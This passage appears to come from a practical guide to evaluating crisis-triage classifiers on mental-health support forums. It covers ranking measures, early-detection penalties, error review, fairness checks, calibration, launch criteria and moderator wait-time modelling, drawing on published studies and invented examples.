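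A more practical way to judge a ranking is to count how many urgent posts moderators find before they run out of time. If a volunteer can read 20 posts in an evening, the forum sorts that evening's posts by score and counts the urgent ones among the top 20. Dividing that count by the evening's total number of urgent posts gives recall at 20, and dividing it by 20 gives precision at 20. Neither measure requires a score threshold.

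When measuring accuracy, the forum should rank each shift's posts separately, because the top places in a single ranking of a whole year might all go to posts from one bad week, more than any moderator could have read in one sitting. The budget should match the hours that moderators work. The test posts also need a realistic base rate of crises, because it limits the recall a ranking can reach. The 2017 test set had 42 crises, so even a perfect ranking would put only 20 of them in the top 20, a recall of 48%. On a day with one crisis, a perfect ranking would reach 100%.

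Counting posts still doesn't account for some taking much longer than others. In this invented example, eight posts are waiting. Posts A, B and C are urgent, and posts D to H are not. Post A takes eight minutes to read and answer, and each of the others takes two.

The forum could score an order by giving each urgent post a value of 1 that shrinks with the time the moderator needs to get to it:

value = 2^(−T ÷ h)

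T is the number of minutes a moderator spends on the posts above a given post, and h is the half-life, the time by which half of moderators would have stopped reading. With a half-life of 10 minutes, an urgent post at the top is worth 1, and one the moderator reaches after 10 minutes is worth 0.5.

| Order | Urgent among first four | Urgent posts finished in 10 minutes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
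| Order of arrival: D, B, E, F, A, G, C, H | 1 of 3 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Classifier 1: A, D, B, C, then the rest | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1.94 |
| Classifier 2: B, D, C, A, then the rest | 3 of 3 | 2 | 2.42 |
| Best possible: B, C, A, then the rest | 3 of 3 | 2 | 2.63 |

For classifier 1, the moderator opens A at once, B after 10 minutes and C after 12, so the total is 1 + 0.50 + 0.44. For classifier 2, the moderator opens B at once, C after 4 minutes and A after 6, so the total is 1 + 0.76 + 0.66. Both classifiers put urgent posts in first, third and fourth place, so their precision and recall are the same at any cutoff. The totals differ only because the time spent on A delays the other urgent posts under classifier 1 but not under classifier 2.

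That result depends on weighting all urgent posts equally, which a forum may not want to do. If A were a crisis, B and C were red, and the forum counted a crisis as three times as important as a red post, classifier 1 would score higher, 3.94 to 3.74. It is better for the people who run the forum to choose these weights openly than to accept the ones built into a standard measure.

### Time-based gain

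The example simplifies a measure called time-biased gain, which Shing, Resnik and Oard (2020) adapted from research on search engines in *A Prioritization Model for Suicidality Risk Assessment*. In their model, a clinician works down a list of people who have posted on Reddit. For each person, the clinician first looks at a summary, then may open the posts, and then may flag the person as high risk. Time-biased gain is a lower bound on the number of high-risk people the clinician can expect to find in the time available.

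Shing and colleagues took the figures for the clinician's behaviour from earlier studies of people searching for documents:

- The clinician spends 4.4 seconds on each summary.
- The clinician opens 64% of the people who are at high risk and 39% of the others.
- Having opened a high-risk person's posts, the clinician flags that person 77% of the time.
- Reading takes 7.8 seconds plus 0.018 seconds per word.

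They proved that the best order puts everyone at high risk first, from the quickest to assess to the slowest, as in the last row of the example.

The extended measure also accounts for long histories. One high-risk person had written 1,326 posts, of which the experts had singled out only two as important. The measure assumes that a clinician stops reading about a person after finding a convincing post, and never reads more than 50, so it also depends on the order of each person's posts. The fastest order sorts them by the chance that a post will settle the question, divided by its length, so a short post comes before a long one that is equally likely to settle it.

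Shing and colleagues tested their model on 242 people whom experts had rated, 42 of them at severe risk. With a half-life of three hours, the model scored 12.49, compared with 11.70 for ranking people with a standard linear classifier and reading their newest posts first. The difference is a little less than one extra person found. The best possible score was 20.39. Even with unlimited time, the imagined clinician finds only 49% of high-risk people (0.64 × 0.77), so no ranking could score above 20.7.

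Reading order made a larger difference than the choice of classifier. When the linear classifier ranked the people, reading each person's posts from newest to oldest instead of oldest to newest raised the score from 10.05 to 11.70. Shing and colleagues suggest this may be because suicidal thoughts worsen over time, or because some people attempted suicide after writing their most serious post. A moderator can read a member's history in the same order without any software.

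The reading speed is the weakest part of the simulation. At 0.018 seconds per word, the clinician reads about 3,300 words a minute, which may be slow enough to see whether a document is on topic but is far too fast to judge whether somebody is in danger. At a realistic speed, the clinician would reach fewer people, and the order would probably matter more. Shing and colleagues planned to measure these figures with their own users. A forum could measure its own by timing its moderators for a week.

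### Penalties for late detection

A person's distress may also emerge over many posts, and a system that notices it after 200 of them is less useful than one that notices after five. eRisk, a yearly research competition, tests this by releasing each person's writing in order. After each release, the system either raises an alert, which is final, or waits for more. Losada, Crestani and Parapar (2017), in *eRISK 2017*, describe the first edition, in which 52 of the 401 test users had depression. They used an error score called ERDE, with these costs for each person:

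- A missed case costs 1.
- A false alarm costs 0.1296, roughly the share of depressed users in the test set.
- A correct alert after k posts costs 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k − o)), where the organisers choose o.
- Correctly raising no alert costs nothing.

The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. With o set to 50, the penalty for a correct alert is less than 0.01 after 45 posts, 0.5 after 50 posts, and 0.99 after 55 posts, which is almost as high as the penalty for never noticing. It is hard to see why a ten-post delay should matter so much at that point and so little before it.

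ERDE can also favour systems that do almost nothing. In 2017, a program that never raised an alert would have scored 0.13, which sounds like a small error. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports that one entry caught 1% of the depressed users and scored 0.11 with o set to 5. Another caught 94% of them, with many false alarms and some delay, but got a worse score of 0.16.

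Parapar and colleagues also object that even a system that detects every case at the first opportunity does not score exactly zero, and that the numbers are hard to interpret. Since 2019 the organisers have therefore also used a measure that Sadeque, Xu and Bethard (2018) proposed in *Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media*. It multiplies F1 by a speed factor. An alert on the first post carries no penalty, and the penalty then rises gradually:

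penalty = −1 + 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.0078 × (k − 1)))

Speed is 1 minus the median penalty over the correct alerts. An alert on the eighth post gets a penalty of about 3%, and one on the 142nd gets 50%. This gradual increase avoids ERDE's sudden jump, but because speed uses the median, it can be high even if a third of the alerts come very late.

The organisers also require each system to score every person's risk after each release, and check who ranks highest. Good decisions do not guarantee a good ranking. In 2025, one team's entry had an F1 of 0.73 for its decisions, and nine of the ten people it ranked highest after the first release were depressed. After 1,000 releases, none of its top ten were, although picking ten people at random would have found about one.

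*Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) describes the same pattern a year later. NDCG@100 is a ranking score that equals 1 when the depressed people are as near the top of the first 100 places as possible. Two teams with F1 scores of 0.78 and 0.76 had an NDCG@100 of only 0.23 after 500 releases. The team with the lowest F1 of the ten that finished, 0.71, had the highest NDCG@100, 0.91. One likely reason is that alerts are final, so F1 cannot get worse after the system has made its decisions, while the ranking changes with every new score. NDCG@100 is the more relevant measure for moderators who work from a ranked list.

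Delay measures developed for depression can give good scores to systems that are too slow for a support forum. Chiu's system never raises an alert before the fifth release, and most of its versions wait for three confident readings in a row so that one emotional post does not trigger an alert. The median alert came at the eighth release or soon after, a delay that both measures barely penalise. Waiting this long may be reasonable when looking for depression over months, but on ReachOut's forum, a system with this rule would not have raised an alert when a member's first post said that they did not feel safe.

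*Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) raises the related objection that ERDE assumes people in the negative group are at no risk. In the competition it describes, those people already had some gambling risk, and the task was to notice when someone's risk became high enough to justify help. The paper suggests setting a time limit for each user based on their behaviour. Support forums pose a similar problem, since many members are in some distress most of the time.

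Both eRisk measures count delay in posts, so the same eight-post delay could span seven weeks for a member who writes weekly and an hour for someone else. For a forum, the number of minutes between a member submitting an urgent post and a moderator opening it is more useful. The forum's logs can supply the first time, and the software can record the second. Reporting the slowest tenth of these delays as well as the median would show long waits, such as those for posts written on a Friday evening.

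## Reading the classifier's mistakes before relying on it

A recall of 50% on 42 crisis posts means that a classifier missed 21, which one person can read in an afternoon. Recall doesn't show why the classifier missed them. Some misses may share a cause that developers can fix, and some of the posts may be mislabeled.

The reviewer works with posts that the classifier was not trained on. They collect every post that the judges labelled amber, red or crisis and the classifier labelled less urgent. For each one, they note the thread, both labels and the classifier's score. They should also read some of the false alarms.

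### How far each post fell

At ReachOut, labelling a crisis post amber could delay the reply, and labelling it green kept it off the to-do list. Two classifiers can therefore have the same crisis recall and do very different amounts of harm. In this invented example, each catches 22 of 42 crises. The penalty is 1 point for a crisis labelled red, 5 for one labelled amber and 20 for one labelled green.

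| | Labelled crisis | Labelled red | Labelled amber | Labelled green | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 22 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 70 |
| Classifier B | 22 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 226 |

The forum has to choose how much weight to give a missed crisis relative to a false alarm, and it can do so by asking people. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, describe a classifier that looks for crises in the messages patients send to Cerebral, an American telehealth company. They asked a group of six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would read to avoid one missed crisis, and the group settled on 20. With that weighting, a message is worth showing to staff if its probability of being a crisis is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%, because 20 times that probability is then greater than the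 probability that there is no crisis. This assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Cerebral's were not, and the threshold that worked best on its data, counting each miss as 20 false alarms, was 1%. A forum could put the same question to its members, since they are the ones harmed by a miss.

Published averages can hide the direction of errors. Krishnan and colleagues tested a prompt that instructed a Gemini model to choose the higher level when in doubt. The model's label was within one level of the psychiatrist's for 91% of posts, but it recognised only 94 of the 212 posts at the most serious level and ranked the other 118 too low. A forum should therefore report the posts ranked too low separately from those ranked too high.

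### What Howard's review found

After building the pretrained classifier that beat the 2017 competition entries, Howard and colleagues read its errors by hand and found the causes below. The examples are invented, and the last column suggests what a forum could try first.

| Cause | Invented example | Error | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague reference to self-harm or suicide | "Might just get it over with tonight" | Crisis ranked lower | Written criteria that cover indirect wording |
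| Abbreviation or placeholder for the word | "Day 3 of wanting to sh" | Crisis ranked lower | A glossary kept by moderators |
| Hopelessness | "There's no version of this that gets better" | Ranked too low | More labelled posts that express it in different words |
| Dissatisfaction with a helpline | "An hour on hold, then they rushed me off" | Red ranked lower | An explicit rule in the criteria |
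| Sensitive topic in cheerful language | "First birthday without Dad. The cake was good though!" | Amber labelled green | More labelled posts with mixed feelings |
| Meaning in the previous post | "I'm fine, stop worrying" | Ranked too low | Adding the previous post to the input |

Classifiers struggle with coded terms they have rarely seen, and Howard and colleagues suggested building word lists for both coded and vague wording. Using the thread as context needs its own test, because the 2017 classifiers that did so were better at finding flagged posts but tended to be worse at finding crises.

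The helpline errors may have begun with the labelling rules. The judges' flowchart covers only dissatisfaction with ReachOut, but Howard and colleagues write that posts complaining about other crisis services should also have been red, so the judges seem to have applied the rule more broadly than they wrote it. The broader rule makes sense because a forum that sends members to a helpline when its moderators are offline has little else to offer someone who has already tried one and given up.

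The review does not count how many errors each cause produced, so a forum cannot use it to decide which cause to fix first. A forum reviewing its own errors should count them and add up the harm from each cause. Ten crisis posts labelled red because of abbreviations may matter less than two labelled green because the classifier ignored the previous post.

If a system has several stages, the reviewer should also record which stage missed each post. At Cerebral, a filter discards every message that contains none of 275 words and phrases, and a word-count classifier scores the rest. Swaminathan and colleagues reviewed all 17 known misses. The filter had discarded four of them because its list lacked phrases such as "tired of being alive". Adding phrases fixes that kind of miss but not the other 13, which passed the filter and then scored too low. The paper is inconsistent about how many crises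 the filter discarded, because one of its tables shows 28. If that number is right, the filter let through 95% of crises, not the reported 99%.

### Wrong labels and wrong predictions

Some apparent misses are labelling mistakes. Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, trained a classifier on conversations from SafeUT, a crisis text service in the western United States whose counsellors had labelled each conversation as lower or higher risk. Four reviewers then reread all 65 test conversations on which the classifier and the counsellor disagreed. They noted whether the person had mentioned suicide, self-injury or abuse, whether emergency services had become involved, whether the person had stopped replying and whether the problem had been resolved. They then chose their own label.

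The reviewers agreed with the classifier on 15 of its 32 misses. For the 33 false alarms, the paper's table implies that they agreed with it on 13, but the text implies about 20. If the table's figure is correct, measuring recall against the reviewers' labels would raise it from about 64% to 80%.

That increase is partly built into the method. When reviewers reread only the disagreements, every label they change turns an error into a success, so the score can only rise. Conversations where the counsellor and the classifier agreed may also contain mistakes, including crises both missed. A fairer review would also include a random sample of those conversations and hide both labels from the reviewers.

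Counsellors could also see a person's earlier contacts with the service, so some of their labels may have been right for reasons not in the text. The reviewer therefore needs a third verdict for posts whose urgency nobody could have judged from what the classifier received, and retraining on the same input won't fix those errors.

Wrong labels do more damage when a program has produced all of them. In *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026) used a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to label 8,346 posts from the social network Bluesky. Classifiers trained on some of those labels reached an F1 of up to 0.92 when tested on others. Two people read 276 of the posts and found 65 that expressed suicidal thoughts. The language model had missed 29 of them, often because they were short, indirect or dependent on context. A classifier that reproduced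 the language model's labels perfectly would miss the same posts and still score 1.00 when tested against those labels.

The 45% miss rate is probably an overestimate for the whole collection, because the sample contained relatively few posts that the model had labelled positive. Weighting for this lowers the estimate to about 27%. Neither reader had clinical training, so their labels may also contain errors.

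When reviewers correct labels, they should report the score both with and without the corrections.

### Hiding words and changing phrases

The listed causes of the classifier's mistakes are still guesses. One way to test them is masking, in which the reviewer hides one word, runs the classifier again and checks whether the label changes.

Howard and colleagues tested the classifier on ten quotes that other researchers had composed from themes in suicide notes. It flagged all ten, labelling three crisis, four red and three amber. All the quotes expressed serious distress, so the test could not measure false alarms. Hiding negations such as "can't" often made a quote look less severe to the classifier, as did hiding "no hope left" or words about loneliness. One of the amber quotes was about hopelessness after long illness, the theme that the classifier had also tended to miss in forum posts.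 It may recognise hopelessness when a member uses the word "hope" but overlook it in other wording.

Masking has limits. In two of the red quotes, hiding any single word made no difference, probably because the remaining words were enough to keep the label. Hiding "what" or "after" made some quotes look more severe, and the researchers could not explain why. A sentence with a word hidden is also unlike anything a member would write.

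Paired posts avoid that last problem. The reviewer writes two natural versions of a post that differ in one phrase and decides beforehand how the classifier should treat each one.

| Suspected cause | First version | Second version | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | "Thinking about self-harm again" | "Thinking about sh again" | Same label |
| Hopelessness | "Rough year, but next year might be better" | "Rough year, and next year will be the same" | Second ranks higher |
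| Dissatisfaction with a helpline | "Rang the helpline and they were lovely" | "Rang the helpline and they hung up on me" | Second is red |
| Second-language wording | "I don't feel safe at home tonight" | "I am not feeling safe in my home this night" | Same label |

A changed label is not enough to confirm the cause, because some classifiers change their answers after almost any kind of edit. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients. Changing the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence of gender bias.

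Each pair therefore needs a control, a third version that changes about as many words as the second but keeps the meaning of the first. If replacing "self-harm" with "sh" lowers the score by 0.30 on average over 50 pairs, and the control rewording lowers it by 0.04, abbreviations are very likely a real cause. If both lower it by 0.15, the classifier is unstable, and whether a member gets onto the to-do list depends partly on how they phrased the post.

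Comparing scores works better than counting changed labels, because a score can fall from 0.95 to 0.85 without changing the label. Yang and colleagues found that measures based on probabilities detected effects far more reliably. Their controls did not hide real effects, since they still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

### Comparing groups of members

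A classifier can have good overall recall but poor recall for one group of members. Suppose that 8 of 42 crisis posts came from members in their first week, and the classifier catches 4 of these 8 and 24 of the other 34. Its recall is 50% for the new members' posts and 71% for the rest, but the 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 8 runs from 16% to 84%, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

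Cerebral's results have the same problem. Swaminathan and colleagues checked patients aged 18 to 21 separately, because they may use different slang and are at higher risk of suicide attempts. Recall was 97.6%, almost the same as for all patients. But the group had only about 40 crises, and the confidence interval went down to 87%, so the classifier could be missing about one in eight of their crises. At SafeUT, Broadbent and colleagues had no demographic data, so they could not make such comparisons.

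The evidence on short posts is limited but consistent with the Bluesky result. In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, a 2026 paper, posts under 50 words apparently accounted for 545 misses and only 132 false alarms. Many of the other misses were requests for advice or everyday complaints. These counts don't show whether the classifier missed a larger share of short posts than of long ones. A forum can find that share for its own classifier by dividing the misses at each length by the number of urgent posts of that length.

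The evidence on ethnicity is more worrying. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, reproduces results from Rai and colleagues, who predicted depression from Facebook posts. When a model was trained on White users' posts, its predictions had a correlation with depression of 0.39 among White users and 0.13 among Black users. Training on Black users' posts left the correlation among Black users at 0.13. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, suggests that people may keep feelings of depression off a public site where others might judge them. If so, the gap could be smaller on an anonymous forum that people join to talk about their feelings, but this needs checking.

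Recall alone can also make a useless classifier look fair. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), which covers calls in Levantine Arabic dialects, several models put all or nearly all calls in the at-risk group, so their recall was 97% to 100% but their precision was only about a third. Translating the calls into English could preserve accuracy, but this still needs testing on other data.

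A forum also cannot rely on a model's general reputation. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, added details of gender, ethnicity and age to otherwise identical texts and measured how much the results changed. On a fairness scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 scored 0.65 on one set of mental-health posts and 0.10 on another. Some of that variation may come from the rewording itself, so Yang's control matters here too.

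Forum logs show which members are new and which posts are short, but not a writer's dialect or first language. Guessing these with software would create more sensitive data about vulnerable people. It is safer to ask members or moderators who write in the dialect or in a second language to compose paired posts. They can write enough to detect a gap even if the test set contains hardly any crises from their group. They should also check some of the labels, because if the judges misread a dialect and labelled a crisis green, a classifier that made the same mistake would count as correct.

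### A random check of posts marked green

So far the review covers only labelled posts. On a live forum, the most dangerous mistakes are among the posts that the classifier marked green, which may number in the thousands. Cerebral's staff recorded a miss when an unflagged crisis message reached them by another route, and the researchers presumed that all other unflagged messages were harmless. Company policy required staff to pass on every crisis message, so they may have caught most of the misses. But if just 0.1% of the 92,676 messages that the filter discarded were unnoticed crisis messages, recall would fall from about 97% to 83%.

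To check, a forum can draw green posts at random and have somebody read them. Suppose the reader finds no urgent post among 300. If the true share of urgent posts is p, the chance of drawing none is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, and for a sample of n posts it is very close to

upper bound = 3 ÷ n

If a check of 300 posts that the classifier marked green finds no urgent ones, as many as 1% of all green posts could plausibly still be urgent. In the 323 days after Milne and colleagues trained ReachOut's moderators, the classifier marked 22,008 posts green, so 1% would be about 220 urgent posts, or nearly five a week. Over the same period, the classifier marked 320 posts as crises.

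| Green posts read | Urgent posts found | Upper bound | Possible misses among 22,008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 220 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 348 |
| 300 | 2 | 2.1% | 462 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% | 66 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 22 |

The last column gives a plausible upper limit on the number of misses, given the result, and the true number could be far lower. Reading 300 posts at 20 seconds each takes under two hours. Reading 3,000 takes almost 17 hours, which a forum could spread over several weeks.

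The reader will overlook some urgent posts too. If they recognise only 80% of them, finding none in 300 posts is about as informative as finding none in 240 with a reader who misses nothing, and the bound rises to 1.25%. Reading the thread helps. Mixing in some flagged posts without saying which they are also helps, because people who expect to find nothing may read less carefully.

Most of the misses are probably among green posts that scored just below the threshold, so it makes sense to read extra posts from that range. The random sample is still needed to find misses among posts that the classifier confidently marked green. A forum can do all this before launch by running the classifier on recent posts without showing moderators the labels.

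### Deciding whether to launch

It is easy to explain away a bad result after seeing it, so the forum should write down its acceptance rule before the final test. A forum of ReachOut's size might start with this one:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The test set has fewer than 40 crises | No decision until the forum has labelled more |
| A crisis in the test set is labelled green | No launch until reviewers have found the cause and a changed classifier passes |
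| More than one urgent post turns up among 1,000 random green posts | No launch |
| Paired posts from one group lose clearly more score than their controls | No launch, unless moderators read every post from that group |
| Crises are labelled red | Launch can go ahead, and reviewers record the causes |
| There are more false alarms than a shift can read | Change the threshold or the staffing, then repeat the checks for misses |

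The minimum number of crises matters because a small test, such as the 2016 one, which had only one crisis, is easier to pass. Even if a classifier labels none of 42 crises green, the upper bound on its true rate of such errors is about 7%.

A strict rule also does harm, because moderators miss urgent posts without triage too, and rejecting an imperfect classifier leaves some people waiting. The forum should run the same checks on its existing routine to see whether the classifier would miss fewer people. The forum can accept more misses from the classifier if moderators use the ranking only as an addition to their current reading than if they stop reading green posts.

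The head of moderation, a clinician and a moderator who has read the missed posts could share the decision, with each able to block the launch. The developers would supply the evidence but have no vote, since they have the strongest interest in having the classifier approved. The signed record should list the known weaknesses in plain language, for example "often misses hopelessness when the member doesn't use the word", so that moderators know what to watch for.

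The classifier should be retested after any change to the model, prompt, threshold, word list or labelling rules. This includes retraining with the same recipe, since Howard's scores varied widely from one run to the next. Reviewers should rerun the old misses and the paired posts to see whether a fix worked and whether it broke something else. But once developers have used those posts to improve the classifier, a good result on them is weak evidence, so the decision to launch requires newly labelled posts and a new random sample of green ones.

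## Fitting the ranking into the moderators' work

A classifier that passes its launch checks is no use if moderators don't look at its results or can't keep up with them. The forum has to decide where the ranking appears, how many posts to show each moderator, and what to display beside each post.

### ReachOut's to-do list

Milne and colleagues built the triage tool into the forum's own pages, so moderators did not need a second program. The classifier labelled each post as soon as a member submitted it. A sidebar listed the crisis, red and amber posts that no moderator had answered, and a small panel under every post showed its label and whether it still needed attention. Moderators reading a thread therefore saw the same labels as those working through the list, and could notice when a worrying post had been labelled green. The classifier could learn from their corrections.

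ReachOut trained moderators to let the community respond to amber posts first, and the interface let them mark such a post as resolved once members had supported the author. Without that option, an amber post with ten supportive replies from members would have stayed on the list, because the list counted only replies from moderators.

A forum that copies this rule can use its logs to choose how long to wait. If nine in ten of the amber posts that get a member's reply get it within three hours, a post that has waited longer will probably not get one. The limit also has to fit the moderators' shifts, because an amber post written 20 minutes before the last shift ends needs a decision before the moderators leave.

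Red and crisis posts have the opposite problem. One reply from a moderator takes them off the list, but one reply rarely ends a crisis. If the member writes back "still the same", that is a new post, and the classifier may label it green. A safer list would keep a crisis open until a moderator closed it. Milne and colleagues make a related point about their own measurements, which treated a post as resolved once a moderator had replied. They write that moderators need to know about worrying posts and be ready to step in, and that a fast reply is not always the best response.

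The weighting towards recall reduced the number of missed posts but made the list longer. The tool that let members add urgent posts could catch some that the classifier missed, since a friend may know what someone means by "bad weather". If the classifier catches 80% of urgent posts and members flag half of the rest, 90% reach the list. ReachOut first released the tool in August 2016 without guidance and held the training session in November. Crisis posts got much faster replies over that period, although several things changed at once.

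### Setting the threshold from costs

The length of the list depends on the threshold, which a forum can set from a cost ratio, as the telehealth company Cerebral did. Suppose a forum decides that missing one urgent post is as bad as 50 false alarms. If a post has probability p of being urgent, leaving it off the list has an expected cost of 50 × p, and showing it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Showing it is better when

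50 × p > 1 − p, which means p > 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%

If missing an urgent post is 50 times as bad as showing moderators a non-urgent one, a post with a 3% chance of being urgent belongs on the list, because the expected loss is 1.5 for leaving it off and 0.97 for showing it. At 1%, the expected losses are 0.5 and 0.99, so the post stays off.

People find it hard to say how many false alarms a missed crisis is worth, but the ratio can be converted into reading time. At a ratio of 50, moderators are willing to read 50 harmless posts to find one additional urgent post. If a harmless post takes 20 seconds to read, that is about 17 minutes, and moderators can say whether they would spend 17 minutes that way.

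### Calibration

The 2% rule works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the posts it gives a 2% probability are urgent, and likewise for every other probability. A classifier can rank posts well and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving every score would leave the order unchanged but push many posts below the threshold.

To check whether the scores match how often posts are urgent, a forum groups posts by score and compares each group's average score with the share that people judged urgent. The posts must come from ordinary days on the forum, because a test set with extra crises would make the scores look too low. In this invented example, people have labelled 10,000 such posts.

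| Score | Posts | Average score | Share really urgent | Urgent posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 7,000 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 35 |
| 1% to 2% | 1,000 | 1.5% | 3% | 30 |
| 2% to 10% | 1,200 | 5% | 10% | 120 |
| Over 10% | 800 | 40% | 55% | 440 |

The classifier's scores are too low. Posts in the second group score below 2%, but 3% of them are urgent, so they belong on the list. Lowering the cut-off to 1% would catch 30 more urgent posts and add 970 false alarms. The forum accepts 50 false alarms for each urgent post caught, so 30 would justify up to 1,500. On a forum with 97 posts a day, the list would grow from about 19 posts a day to 29. The forum could instead keep the 2% cut-off and replace each score with the share of posts at that score that were urgent.

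Scores can be too high as well, often because the training set contained more urgent posts than the live forum does. If the urgent posts in both look alike, and so do the others, this correction works:

corrected odds = classifier's odds × (odds of an urgent post on the live forum ÷ odds in the training set)

In ReachOut's 2016 training set, 16% of posts were urgent, compared with at most about 8% on the live forum. If a classifier trained on that set gave a post a 10% chance of being urgent, the chance on the live forum would be about 5%. Giving rare labels extra weight in training, as ReachOut did, also distorts the probabilities, so a forum that does this should check calibration afterwards.

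### How long posts wait

A fixed penalty per false alarm ignores how long each one delays the posts behind it in the queue. The same problem arises in radiology, where software moves suspicious scans to the front of the reading list, and researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have calculated the effect on waiting times. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* that their method works for any algorithm that sorts cases into two groups, so it can also describe a forum's queue.

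In this example, one moderator spends an average of ten minutes on each post. Posts arrive at random, about 5.4 an hour, which keeps the moderator busy 90% of the time. The time per post varies as queueing models usually assume, with many posts taking little time and a few taking much longer. Posts that the classifier ranks as urgent, including false alarms, take up 20% of the moderator's time. The moderator finishes each post before opening the next.

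Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give a formula for this case. With two groups of posts and the same average time for each, it simplifies to

- wait for posts ranked as urgent = R ÷ (1 − u)
- wait for all other posts = R ÷ ((1 − u) × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of time the moderator is busy, 0.9, and u is the share spent on posts ranked as urgent, 0.2. R is the average time a new post waits for the moderator to finish the current one. With this spread of times, a busy moderator has an average of ten minutes left on the current post, so R is 0.9 × 10, or 9 minutes. Without triage, posts wait an average of R ÷ (1 − b), or 90 minutes.

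The second column shows results for a quieter forum, where the moderator is busy half the time and the classifier moves the same share of posts to the front.

| Average wait in minutes | Busy 90% of the time | Busy 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Every post, first come, first served | 90 | 10 |
| Posts ranked as urgent | 11.3 | 5.6 |
| All other posts | 112.5 | 11.3 |
| Urgent posts, if recall is 50% | 61.9 | 8.4 |
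| Urgent posts, if recall is 80% | 31.5 | 6.8 |

On the busy forum, an urgent post that the classifier catches waits about 11 minutes instead of 90. An urgent post that it misses waits about 112 minutes, 22 minutes longer than it would without a classifier. The average wait for urgent posts falls once recall passes 22%. The classifier moves the same share of all posts to the front (0.2 ÷ 0.9), so picking that many posts at random would leave the average unchanged. Any classifier that does better than chance therefore shortens the average wait for urgent posts, but that average combines waits of 11 minutes with waits of almost two hours.

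A forum can limit the harm to the second group by having moderators open the oldest unflagged post after every few flagged ones.

On the quieter forum, triage shortens the wait for a caught post by about four minutes and lengthens it for a missed one by about one minute. Thompson and colleagues likewise found that triage helps most in busy, short-staffed clinics. Averages over a whole day can hide busy periods. If 30 posts have built up overnight and the moderator starts with the oldest, an urgent post among them waits behind 14.5 others on average, or 145 minutes. With triage, the moderator opens it first if the classifier has caught it. A forum staffed for only part of the day may need a ranking mainly for the first hour of each shift.

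The same formula works with more than two groups. Suppose the single moderator answers every post in strict order of label, and the posts have the mix of labels that ReachOut's classifier assigned after the training session.

| Label | Share of posts | Average wait in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 1.0% | 9.1 |
| Red | 6.9% | 9.8 |
| Amber | 22.1% | 13.3 |
| Green | 70.0% | 123.3 |

A crisis post wrongly labelled red would wait less than a minute longer and one labelled amber about four minutes longer, but one labelled green would wait almost two hours longer. This fits Milne and colleagues' argument that the line between green and flagged matters most. ReachOut's moderators did not work in this order, since they held back on amber posts and never answered most green ones. They could hardly have answered everything, because at ten minutes each the forum's 97 posts a day would have taken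 16 hours, compared with about five hours for the 29 flagged ones.

### Interruptions and posts outside the classifier's task

Thompson and colleagues assumed that a radiologist sets aside the current scan when an urgent one arrives. A moderator who did this would open posts ranked as urgent after 2.5 minutes on average, while the other posts would wait about 115 minutes, including interruptions. Interrupting may be sensible when the current post is about exams, but it would be a poor rule for someone halfway through a reply to a distressed member. A moderator who has started an escalation cannot stop at all.

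False alarms can also delay the posts that triage is meant to speed up. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a radiologist who was busy 80% of the time and had software to detect one kind of stroke, a blocked large artery. As they lowered the software's threshold, the time saved for patients with this stroke rose until about 20% of the other patients were flagged by mistake, and then fell. Patients with bleeding around the brain, which no software was used to detect, had an average delay of under 15 minutes at the best threshold. Their delay grew to about 50 minutes as false alarms increased.

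A classifier trained to recognize only suicide risk can delay help for people in other kinds of danger. It would move posts about suicidal thoughts ahead, while a member who wrote "Dad's been drinking and I've locked my door" would wait longer than without the ranking. The classifier therefore needs training examples of every kind of danger moderators handle.

### Scores and highlighted words

The software can help a moderator judge a listed post by showing a score, highlighted words or the surrounding messages. A calibrated probability is useful for setting the threshold, but showing it to moderators may be a bad idea. With a threshold of 2%, many posts on the list will have a score of 3% or 5%. A moderator who sees "3%" may reasonably skip the post, although the forum has already decided that such posts are worth reading. A colour with a rule attached, such as "reply as soon as possible",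 avoids this.

Highlighted words give the moderator a reason for the flag. Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task*, argue that whoever follows up with a person at risk also needs to know why that person's writing was flagged. In the competition, 15 teams used language models to search the posts of 125 Reddit users for evidence supporting the risk levels that experts had already assigned. The teams highlighted phrases or wrote short summaries, and the organisers compared these with evidence that two clinical psychology students had marked.

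A program that highlights a whole post will include every important phrase, so one of the measures penalised long highlights. If the students had marked 20 words and a model marked 100, the measure divided the model's recall by five. Penalising length also makes sense on a moderator's screen, since highlighting everything saves no reading time.

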